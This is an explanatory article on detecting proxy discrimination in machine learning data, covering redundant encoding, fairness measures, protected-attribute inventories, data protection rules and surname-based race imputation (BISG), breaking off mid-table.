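# Detecting proxy discrimination and protected attributes in machine learning training data

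## What a proxy is, and why deleting race or sex from the data is not enough

Proxy discrimination happens when a decision depends on a neutral-looking fact about a person that stands in for a trait such as race or sex. The practice is much older than computers, but machine learning has changed it, because a model trained on hundreds of facts about each person can separate racial groups, or men from women, even though its data contain no column for race or sex and nobody intended the result. Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use such models, often for decisions that anti-discrimination law covers. Anyone checking one of these models has to find out what can be inferred about the trait from the data and, separately, how that information affects the model's output.

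The data usually form a table with one row per person. Most columns hold *features*, recorded facts that might help with a prediction, such as income or years at the current address. One column holds the *label*, the outcome to predict, such as whether a past borrower repaid a loan. A learning algorithm searches the rows for patterns that connect features to labels and produces a *classifier*, a function that takes a new person's features and returns a prediction. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates this with a spam filter. People mark old messages as spam or not spam, and the computer works out which phrases and sending addresses are associated with spam, without anyone giving it rules for recognizing spam.

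A *protected attribute* is a personal trait that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. In United States law, these traits include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. A *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. In redlining, a well-known example, lenders denied services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. They could use an applicant's address without asking about race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes less familiar cases, including a lending algorithm that does not use race but rejects people who attended a particular high school, and a promotion algorithm that does not use sex but penalises paternity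 leave.

Researchers use the term *fairness through unawareness*, or blindness, for deleting the protected columns before training and doing nothing more. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) dismissed this policy as ineffective in one sentence of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. US lenders have to leave race and sex out of their models, but they also check the remaining features for obvious proxies, according to interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in the US financial industry in *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026). Some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and bar the red ones from models altogether.

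### Redundant encoding

Deletion fails because of *redundant encoding*, which means that other features already contain the information in the deleted column. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) included discrimination based on redundant encoding in a "catalog of evils" that they wanted a fair classifier to rule out. This form of discrimination replaces an explicit test for group membership with another test that is nearly equivalent in practice. For example, a company could delete a social media user's sex and whether the user is interested in men or women, but sexual orientation would very likely still be recoverable. An informal study had already predicted whether a man was interested in men from the declared preferences of his male friends. Over months or years of online activity, they wrote, group membership may be "embedded holographically in the history",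 so that no single deletion removes it. The encoding can exist without the company or the user knowing about it.

Dwork and colleagues treat redlining as one form of redundant encoding, and they extend it in a way that matters for measurement. Their version includes a business cutting off an area where a group's share exceeds its share of the population, even if the group is not a majority there.

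Most features carry far less information than an address in a segregated city, but many weak signals together can reveal a person's group. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One visit is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds of comparable signals. Suppose two groups are the same size and a feature follows a bell curve in both, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess at a person's group from this feature is right about 54% of the time. With 100 such features, all independent, it is right 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice.

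A model can learn to use information about race even after the race column is deleted, because training adjusts the model in whatever way makes its predictions match the labels more closely. Suppose that race is correlated with default in a lender's records, perhaps because of differences in inherited wealth. If the data includes a race column, giving that column some weight reduces the model's errors. After the column is deleted, weighting a combination of other features that tracks race reduces the errors in much the same way. No step in training checks what that combination represents. If the remaining features fully encode race, the resulting classifier is essentially the same as one trained with the race column.

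The textbook chapter illustrates this with a fictitious start-up that predicts income from DNA. Genes reveal ancestry, and in some countries ancestry correlates with income, so the classifier would beat random guessing by inferring ancestry, even though nobody had asked it to. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) states the general principle that if the outcome is associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

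Some datasets encode the protected attribute more completely than others, and a short list of carefully chosen features may hardly encode it at all. When the encoding is partial, deleting the attribute can make a model misjudge the risk of whole groups. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 personal loans made through a US online platform in 2019. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a model on the same features, without race or gender. This blind model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Putting race and gender back in would correct the errors, but fair lending law forbids it. If the other features had encoded race and gender completely, putting them back should have made little difference. A blind model can therefore have enough information to treat groups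 differently without having enough to estimate their risk correctly.

### Simple and complex proxies

A *simple proxy* is a single feature that reveals a protected attribute. For example, Adult, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test fairness methods, records each person's sex and their relationship to the head of the household. Weerts and colleagues cross-tabulated the two columns. Of the people recorded as "Husband", 19,715 are male and one is female; of those recorded as "Wife", 2,328 are female and three are male. Even without the sex column, the relationship column reveals the sex of about 45% of the 48,842 people in the dataset. It is much less informative for everyone else, in categories such as "Own-child" or "Unmarried".

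A *complex proxy* is a set of features that reveal the attribute only in combination. Weerts and colleagues describe a school that admitted only boys before becoming mixed. Having attended the school is weak evidence of sex, because many of its graduates are women, and graduation year alone is no evidence. But someone who graduated from the school before the change is certainly male.

In the extreme case, each feature alone carries no information about group membership. For example, both groups might answer "yes" half the time to each of two yes-or-no questions, but members of one group always give the same answer to both, and members of the other always give different answers. The two answers together then identify everyone's group. A reviewer who checks variables one at a time, as lenders with colour-coded lists partly do, will miss a proxy like this.

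Whether a model can exploit a complex proxy also depends on the type of model. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of an attribute that equals the product of two features. A model that only adds up weighted features would struggle to recover the attribute because it has trouble expressing a product, but a more flexible model could recover it exactly.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) summarises work by Fuster and colleagues on mortgage data. They found that replacing a traditional underwriting model with machine learning widened the disparities between racial and ethnic groups, mainly because the new model could fit more complicated patterns, not because any input resembled a protected trait. But these two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that can fit complicated patterns can also combine several innocent-looking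 inputs into a proxy.

### A worked example, and the basic measures

A hypothetical lender receives applications from 1,000 people. Of these applicants, 300 belong to group G, whose members share a protected attribute. The lender has no record of who belongs to G, but it knows which applicants live in the city's North district.

| | North | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group G | 240 | 60 | 300 |
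| Others | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| All applicants | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, the group's share of all records, is 30%. Among North residents the share is 240 out of 380, or 63%, and elsewhere it is about 10%. Learning an applicant's district therefore shifts the odds considerably, and the *Bayes factor* expresses by how much. It is the number of times more common a feature value is inside the group than outside it. North is home to 80% of G and 20% of the others, which gives 0.8/0.2 = 4. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper on proxies in lending by an employee of the loan company Upstart, uses Bayes' rule to connect these quantities:

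odds of membership given the feature = Bayes factor × odds of membership beforehand

Here the prior odds are 300 to 700, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1.71, or 240 to 140, which is a probability of 63%. The formula separates the strength of the evidence from the size of the group. If G made up only 3% of applicants and the Bayes factor were still 4, North residents would be 11% G, even though the district would be as informative as before.

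Another common measure, the *AUC* (area under the curve), uses all the values of a feature at once. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If each North resident scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, a random member of G scores higher than a random non-member with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two tie with probability 0.32. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same measure to whole datasets by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and using its AUC as the strength of the proxies.

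Suppose the lender now refuses everyone in North and approves everyone else. It approves 60 of the 300 members of G (20%) and 560 of the 700 others (80%). The *adverse impact ratio* is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the comparison group's rate, here 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates, which means a ratio of 1.

Both measures compare decisions without accounting for who would have repaid. Coots and colleagues call adverse impact ratios the most common way to assess the fairness of lending algorithms, and point out that a low ratio may reflect real differences in creditworthiness. Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving applicants who are likely to repay in one group and applicants who are unlikely to repay in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, if the groups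 default at different rates, even a perfect predictor of default would violate demographic parity.

They proposed *equal opportunity* as an alternative. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. Its verdict depends on the labels, as two versions of the loan example show:

- Suppose that 90% of applicants would repay, in both groups and in every district. Then 270 members of G would repay and the rule approves 54 of them, or 20%. Among the others it approves 504 of 630, or 80%. The rule fails badly.
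- Suppose instead that everybody in North would default and everybody elsewhere would repay. Now the rule approves every good borrower in both groups and satisfies equal opportunity perfectly.

The adverse impact ratio is 0.25 in both versions. The equal opportunity criterion distinguishes them, but only if the lender's records of who repaid are unbiased.

### Having a proxy and using one

People use the word "proxy" in more than one sense, which causes much confusion. Tschantz compares two sentences: "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first describes a population, so anyone with a table of addresses and races can check it before a model exists. The second describes how a particular model produces its outputs, which such a table can't confirm.

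In the loan example, district is a proxy for G whatever the lender does. If the lender had approved people on income alone, the AUC would still be 0.80, but the lender would not be using district as a proxy for G.

Tschantz broke down the definitions in earlier work into seven relations between the proxy, the protected attribute it stands in for (which Tschantz calls the "target") and the model's output. Four directly connect two of these, and the other three are second-order, meaning that one relation causes another.

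| Relation | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The proxy predicts the protected attribute | District predicts G with an AUC of 0.80 |
| Proxy use | The proxy's value helps to determine the output | Moving an applicant out of North changes the decision |
| Target unused | The attribute itself does not determine the output | The rule has no input for G |
| Bottom-line impact | The outputs differ by group | 20% approved against 80% |
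| Consequential use | Using the proxy causes the group difference | Without district, the rule would treat all applicants alike |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the proxy because it predicts the attribute | Unknown |
| Substitution | The model uses the proxy because the attribute is missing | Unknown |

Consequential use requires the disparity to result from the model's use of a proxy. A model might give district a tiny weight while a minimum income requirement caused almost all of the gap in approvals. It would then use a proxy and produce a disparity, but the proxy would contribute little to the disparity.

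The two "unknown" entries concern why the lender chose to use district. It might have done so because North residents tend to belong to G, or because it has no staff in North to collect debts. The counts in the table would be the same either way.

Capacity-induced use and substitution often occur together, as when a model trained without the race column uses postcode instead because postcode tracks race. But either can occur without the other, and Tschantz gives an abstract example of each that can be adapted to lending. Suppose that group membership and an expensive employment check both predict default accurately enough for the lender's purposes, but are unrelated to each other. The lender would prefer to use group membership but is barred from doing so, so it pays for the check instead. This is substitution, even though the check reveals nothing about the group. Capacity-induced use can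 occur without substitution under a learning method such as ridge regression, which tends to spread weight over every feature that correlates with the outcome. If postcode predicts default only because it tracks race, the method will use postcode for that reason even when the race column is available, so postcode is not a replacement for race.

Tschantz treats these relations as matters of degree and finds no subset of them that is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. Later work has mostly kept to the first two in the table. Weerts and colleagues build their legal framework on capacity and use, and they explain why a model might not use a proxy that has capacity. Photographs of faces reveal skin colour, but a system trained on them does not necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. A proxy that does not help to predict the outcome will probably get no weight.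 A proxy that does help may also get no weight if better features are available and the training method penalises complexity. Capacity and use therefore need separate statistical tests, because a result for one does not establish the other.

Capacity is by far the easier of the two to find, and perhaps too easy, because an auditor who searched long enough could flag nearly every column in a dataset as a proxy. Almost any feature correlates a little with race, and the correlation depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to the protected attribute across the world, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated again in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta.

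Even a strong ability to predict a protected attribute may not make a feature a proxy in a useful sense. The gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, so a genetic test for it is, statistically, a proxy for race. Tschantz finds it odd to say that a doctor who uses the test to predict the disease is using a proxy for race, because the test has much more to do with the disease than race does. One definition that Tschantz considers, from Kraemer and colleagues, counts a feature as a proxy only if the protected attribute is more strongly associated with the outcome than the feature is. Under this definition the genetic test is not a proxy, but neither is a postcode that predicts loan default better than race does, no matter how much of the postcode's predictive power comes from race.

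## Finding the protected attributes that a dataset records

The lender in the loan example had no record of who belonged to group G, but many organisations do hold such a record, sometimes without realising it. An auditor therefore looks for one before estimating anything. The auditor lists every column that records a protected attribute and notes where its values came from.

The inventory starts from a legal list of protected traits, because different laws protect different traits. The table compares the UK's Equality Act 2010, which covers areas such as employment and services; the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending; and the "special categories" of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

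| Attribute | Equality Act | US credit law | GDPR special categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Yes, including colour, nationality and national origin | Yes, with colour and national origin as separate bases | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | Yes, for people old enough to sign a contract | No |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Religion only | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | No | Yes, as health data |
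| Sexual orientation | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Gender reassignment | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Marital status | Marriage and civil partnership | Yes | No |
| Pregnancy and maternity | Yes | Not named | Pregnancy, as health data |
| Political opinions, union membership | Not named | No | Yes |
| Genetic data, biometric identifiers | No | No | Yes |
| Income from public assistance, past use of consumer credit rights | No | Yes | No |

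Unlike the other two lists, the GDPR list is meant to restrict the handling of data that could expose people to harm, whatever the data is used for. It therefore includes union membership but not sex or age, so a company that used it as a checklist for discrimination would miss two attributes that most customer databases contain. More than one list can apply to the same decision. For example, the US credit statute does not mention disability but the Fair Housing Act does, so a mortgage lender needs to check both lists.

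### Matching columns to the list

With the list in hand, the auditor reads through the column names, the data dictionary and a sample of values. Columns called "sex" or "ethnicity" are easy. Others record a protected attribute under a different name:

- A title such as "Mrs" gives a person's sex and usually their marital status. Pronouns give gender, and a change of pronouns in the record's history may reveal gender reassignment.
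- Nationality codes and preferred language point to national origin.
- Payroll codes can show pregnancy leave, and deductions for union dues show union membership.
- Some identity numbers have personal details built in. French social security numbers start with 1 for men and 2 for women, followed by the year and month of birth.

Some of these columns record a protected attribute more or less by definition, as a title column does when it contains "Mrs". Others, such as preferred language, are only evidence of the attribute and are better described as proxies. The inventory should flag both kinds, because the auditor can measure the strength of the evidence later.

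Free-text fields, such as a loan officer's notes or a reference letter, need a separate search. The usual method, searching for keywords, produces many false alarms because most of the useful words have several meanings. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) describes searching language model training text for 97 keywords in ten classes of protected attribute. To reduce the false alarms, the researchers wrote a short definition for each keyword and trained a model to judge whether the word had that meaning in its sentence. The phrase "Asian match fixing gang", for example, contains a keyword but does not give a particular person's race. Keyword searches also miss people whose race or religion is apparent only from context.

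### How a person's race gets into a record

The last step is to record who assigned each value and how. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to do this for the best-known dataset in fairness research. Journalists at ProPublica had used it to compare the scores that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, gave to Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The sheriff's office supplied the records, which classified defendants as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. One of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Race in police records may come from a person's own answer, another state record or an officer's impression, and the race recorded for one person can change between records within one jurisdiction.

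A recorded race is therefore a measurement, and there are several things it might measure. Hanna and colleagues adapt a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth:

| What is measured | Typical method | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open-ended question | Voting, social networks, attitudes |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement, from appearance or after an interaction | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice |
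| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, socioeconomic disparities |

The same man might describe himself as Afro-Dominican in an interview, tick "Hispanic" on a bank's form and appear as "Black" in a police record. All three descriptions are valid, but they suit different tests. An auditor who wants to know whether loan officers treat applicants differently in person would prefer observed race, because officers react to what they see and hear. Banks mostly hold self-reported race, but US mortgage data contain both. If an applicant declines to answer in person, the lender must record race based on appearance or surname and report that it did so, which lets an auditor analyse these records separately.

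Hanna and colleagues also cite research in which people's racial self-identification changed with their arrest records and class position. This complicates auditing a crime prediction model, because the race column may depend partly on the arrests that the model uses as features.

Even random errors in recorded group membership distort the results. In the loan example, the lender approved 20% of group G and 80% of the others, an adverse impact ratio of 0.25. If an auditor's membership column were wrong for a tenth of the people in each group, the people listed as G would be 270 real members and 70 others, of whom the lender approved 110, or 32%. The approval rate for people listed as non-members would be 77%, and the ratio would rise to 0.42, making the lender look considerably fairer although its decisions were the same. Errors that depend on income or on the decision can push the ratio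 in either direction.

Wang (2025) points out in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that age changes predictably, gender changes unpredictably, and race usually stays the same but depends on context. An old date of birth is still good evidence of someone's age, but an old gender field may be out of date. Wang also discusses people whom the standard categories leave out. An auditor might reasonably count multiracial people in another racial category or as a separate group, but non-binary people by definition do not belong in either of the other gender categories.

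### When the categories change

Categories also change over time. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the race and ethnicity categories that federal agencies use. Its 1977 standard had five groups and, according to a history that Hanna and colleagues quote, spread to "many if not most large corporations". In 1997 OMB split Asians from Pacific Islanders and made "Hispanic or Latino" an ethnicity, separate from five categories of race. It also let people choose more than one race.

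In March 2024, OMB (2024) merged race and ethnicity into a single question that allows several answers, and separated "Middle Eastern or North African" from "White". *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* describes the resulting seven minimum categories as "socio-political constructs" with no biological or genetic definition. The directive standardises the categories for agencies that collect the data, but does not oblige any agency to collect it.

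Splitting the "White" category shows how a merged category can hide a disparity. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants tick "White" on the old form, and 50 of them have Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds. The lender approves 25 of these 50 and 760 of the other 950. With the old form, an auditor sees only a 78.5% approval rate for white applicants and will probably use it as the benchmark for everyone else. With the new form, the auditor can see that the approval rate is 50% for Middle Eastern or North African applicants and 80% for the other white applicants, a ratio of about 0.63.

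Datasets will mix the old and new categories for years. Federal agencies have until 28 September 2029 to switch their data collections, six months later than first planned, according to the law firm Ogletree. OMB (2026) has given them until March 2027 to submit their plans. A person who ticked both "Hispanic" and "White" on the old questions may tick only "Hispanic" on the new one, so an apparent change in the number of white applicants to a lender could come entirely from the new form. An auditor who combines several years of data has to record which version of the form each row used.

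The census may stop supplying these figures. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Civil rights advocates and researchers warned that this would endanger the data used to enforce anti-discrimination laws. The proposal is likely to face legal challenges, and a new administration could reverse it in 2029.

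Good documentation would save auditors much of this work. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, covers whether a dataset identifies subpopulations such as age or gender groups, how it identifies them and how they are distributed. It also covers sensitive data such as ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Data statements, a similar format for language datasets, include the demographics of both the speakers and the people who labelled the text. Neither format helps much if the publisher never knew how an upstream agency assigned race, as with the Broward County records.

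### Automated scanning

Checking every column by hand is practical for a table with 40 columns but slow for a company with thousands. Three main types of software can do a first pass. Rule-based scanners look for known patterns, such as the format of an email address. Column classifiers are small models trained on labelled columns. More recently, researchers have used large language models to classify columns from their names and sample values.

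Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann (2025), in *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model*, compared how well one tool of each type could tell whether a column held personal data. The tools were Presidio, Microsoft's open-source scanner, which combines patterns with some machine learning; CASSED, a column classifier; and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also received the dataset's description and the names of the other columns. The table gives macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed columns and false alarms and gives personal and non-personal columns equal weight.

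| Test data | Columns | Presidio | CASSED | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSSI, mostly synthetic | 6,272 | 0.793 | 0.996 | 0.766 |
| Kaggle datasets | 246 | 0.293 | 0.349 | 0.902 |
| OpenML datasets | 258 | 0.684 | 0.501 | 0.964 |
| Hospital records | 163 | 0.662 | 0.724 | 0.829 |

CASSED's near-perfect score was on DeSSI, and it had been trained on other columns from that dataset. On the hospital records it failed to flag a column named "marital_status" with values such as "MARRIED" and "DIVORCED". GPT-4o did much better on the smaller collections, perhaps because it could use the context, though it may also have seen the popular Kaggle and OpenML datasets in training. It also made odd mistakes, such as missing a column of email addresses whose header was a random string. Agisha Ntwali and colleagues concluded that all three tools still missed too many personal columns for practical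 use. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so its scores probably underestimate what a language model can do now.

Context also helps reduce false alarms. For example, an address column is sensitive when it lists people's homes but not when it lists company offices. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) used a language model to predict each column's type from its name and five values, then reassess the flagged columns using the whole table. On 66 tables with 2,061 columns, which they had labelled by hand, this approach found 94% of the sensitive columns, against 63% for commercial tools, and raised fewer false alarms.

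These figures don't directly measure how well the tools find protected attributes, because both studies tested for personal or identifying data, which is a much broader category. A ticket number can be personal data, and a tool could score well by finding names and phone numbers while missing religion. Telkamp and Hulsebos also graded columns by how easily they identify someone, so demographic columns got only a "moderate" rating. A scanner for discrimination audits would need the legal list of protected attributes in its instructions and a test set labelled against that list. It should also err towards flagging too much, since a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute but may never learn about a missed column. Sending samples of sensitive columns to an online model may itself break privacy rules, which is partly why Telkamp and Hulsebos included models small enough to run locally.

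### Rules on holding sensitive data for testing

Testing for discrimination requires information that privacy law, and some anti-discrimination law, is meant to keep from decision-makers. An organisation may therefore want to collect race data that its dataset lacks, or may not be allowed to use race data that it already has.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because federal law requires lenders to collect some of this information. A car lender usually has to test its model without this information or estimate it from names and addresses. British law is more permissive. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, as long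 as they do not use the data for decisions about particular individuals.

The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception for bias testing, but only for *providers* (organisations that develop a system or have it developed) of *high-risk* systems, which include many hiring and credit tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that exception with a wider one, Article 4a, which also covers *deployers* (organisations that use a system) and AI systems and models that are not high-risk.

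Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data only to the extent "strictly necessary" for the bias checks that the Act already requires of them. Everyone else has to show strict necessity in view of biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. For them the article creates no duty to test. All of them must also meet six conditions:

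- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for detecting and correcting the bias.
- Technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
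- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties could hinder outside auditors, who might have to send their code to the company and receive only totals. The deletion rule suits a single test better than continuous monitoring, because a company that has corrected one bias may need the same data a year later to check for another. Article 4a creates neither problem for tests by sex or age, which are not special categories, but the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply.

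The EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, supported the wider exception in principle but wanted it narrower than the European Commission had proposed. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) accepted that undetected bias can harm more people than the testing does, but objected that the draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The final text restored the stricter wording. The authorities also asked lawmakers to limit testing of systems outside the high-risk class to cases where the possible harm is serious enough to justify using such data. The final article lists the relevant kinds of harm but sets no threshold for how serious they must be, so companies will have to judge that themselves, under the supervision of the same authorities.

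## Estimating group membership when the dataset does not record it

A lender that is not allowed to ask applicants about race still has their names and addresses. An auditor can use this information to calculate an *imputed group membership*, an estimated probability that a person belongs to a group. The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came from health care research. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in several cases against car lenders, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013. Voting researchers also use it, because most states do not ask voters their race. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) uses it to estimate the race of voters in Los Angeles.

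### From a surname and an address to a probability

BISG combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial breakdown of the people who have each common surname. The other gives the number of people of each race in each area, which can be as small as a city block. The formula is

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The auditor calculates the product for each race, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. P(place | race) is the fraction of all people of that race who live in the area, as *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains.

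The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each race given a surname by P(place | race, surname), the chance that someone of that race and surname lives in a particular place. Census tables do not include this probability, so BISG assumes that surname and place are independent within each race and uses P(place | race) instead.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group G, so the odds of membership are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A person with that surname lives in an area where half the residents belong to G, in a country where a quarter of the population does. Members of G are then three times as likely as other people to live in that area, a Bayes factor of 3. The odds become 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, a probability of 82%. Multiplying by the area's own 50:50 odds would be a mistake, because the surname figure already reflects how common G is in the country.

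*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), a paper on measuring bias at LinkedIn, gives the example of a person with the surname Diaz in ZIP code 90403. BISG estimates that this person has an 81% chance of being Hispanic, a 13% chance of being white and a 4% chance of being Asian or Pacific Islander.

The independence assumption is that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to address. This is often false. The census category "Asian" includes people of Indian, Chinese and Vietnamese origin, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Relatives with the same surname also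 often live near each other. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) partly corrects for this by adding voter-file data on how common each surname is in each place.

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds another factor, P(first name | race). If the person in the example has a first name that is twice as common in G as outside it, the odds rise from 4.5 to 9 and the probability to 90%. BIFSG assumes that first names, surnames and places are independent within each race. If some first names and surnames tend to occur together, as they do among Asian Americans from the same country, BIFSG counts some evidence twice and its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

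### Accuracy by group

Six southern states ask voters for their race, which lets researchers check the estimates. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used data on more than 38 million voters in all six states. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) used data on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. Both studies applied BIFSG and assigned each voter the most likely race. The table shows the percentage of each group that BIFSG labeled correctly.

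| Self-reported race | Six states, women | Six states, men | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6 | 91.9 | 91 |
| Hispanic | 79.0 | 85.8 | 79 |
| Black | 77.8 | 76.0 | 65 |
| Asian | 55.2 | 64.8 | 57 |

The North Carolina column comes from the study's counts. The 74% accuracy that Xin and colleagues report for Black voters is the share of voters labelled Black who are Black. Only 65% of Black voters were labelled Black.

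White voters are identified best, partly because they are the majority and so most doubtful cases are labelled white. Many Black Americans have surnames such as Williams or Brown that are also common among white Americans, so the estimate depends heavily on where they live and is often wrong for Black people in mostly white areas. In North Carolina, BIFSG labelled almost a third of Black voters as white. The figure for Black voters is lower there than in the six states, perhaps because Xin and colleagues used ZIP code areas, which are larger than the blocks Dasanaike used.

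Overall accuracy does not show these differences. McCartan and colleagues correctly identified the race of 79.6% of a sample of North Carolina voters, but labelling everyone white would have been correct about 71% of the time.

Native Americans are hard to identify because they make up only about 0.7% of the US population in the census categories that BISG uses. Even if a person's name and address were 20 times as common among Native Americans as among everyone else, the probability that the person is Native American would be only 12%, so outside areas with large Native populations, another race will almost always be more likely. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, estimated the racial make-up of neighbourhoods in North Carolina, where Native Americans were less than 1% of voters. Their average error for the Native American share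 was 0.68 percentage points. The census also undercounts minority groups, which makes the inputs less reliable.

The Census Bureau's latest name tables, published in April 2026, list only names that at least 100 people had in 2020. They leave out the surnames of about 10% of the population, and for these people BISG relies on the racial make-up of the area. In the two states that Dasanaike and Imai studied, missing surnames affect 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters.

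eBISG uses a language model to convert each name into a series of numbers, so that names with similar spellings or origins get similar numbers. A second model learns from the listed names how these numbers relate to race, then uses them to estimate race for unlisted names. For Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames in North Carolina, a version that uses the full name cut the neighbourhood-level error from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points. It did not reduce the error for Native Americans.

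Many countries have no table of names by race. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) instead starts from lists of names typical of each group, which a large language model can write. The method groups similar names into clusters and compares how common each cluster is in different areas with how common each group is there. If a cluster is frequent wherever a group is numerous, its names probably belong to that group. The lists can be incomplete or skewed because the geographic comparison calibrates the estimates. In tests on US voter files, the method was about as accurate as ordinary BISG.

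Marriage causes a different kind of error, because a woman who takes her husband's surname also takes on its racial associations. Dasanaike studied women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and now shared it with a man of another race in their household. BIFSG correctly identified 10.9% of the Hispanic women in this group from their current surname, but 50.6% from their previous one.

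### Why accurate probabilities can still give the wrong gap

Auditors usually want to compare groups rather than determine any one person's race, and there are two common ways to do this with imputed membership. *Thresholding* assigns each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it is high enough, or to their most likely group. *Weighting* counts each person partly in every group, so someone with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member.

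Both can be badly wrong even when every probability is correct. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender with 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood, 70 from advantaged group A and 30 from disadvantaged group B, and 100 in a poor neighbourhood, where the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows only where applicants live, so everyone in the rich neighbourhood has a 70% chance of belonging to A. The first two policies in the table come from the paper, and the third adds a lender that discriminates openly. The gap is A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

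| Lending policy | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor area | 40 | 100 | 40 |
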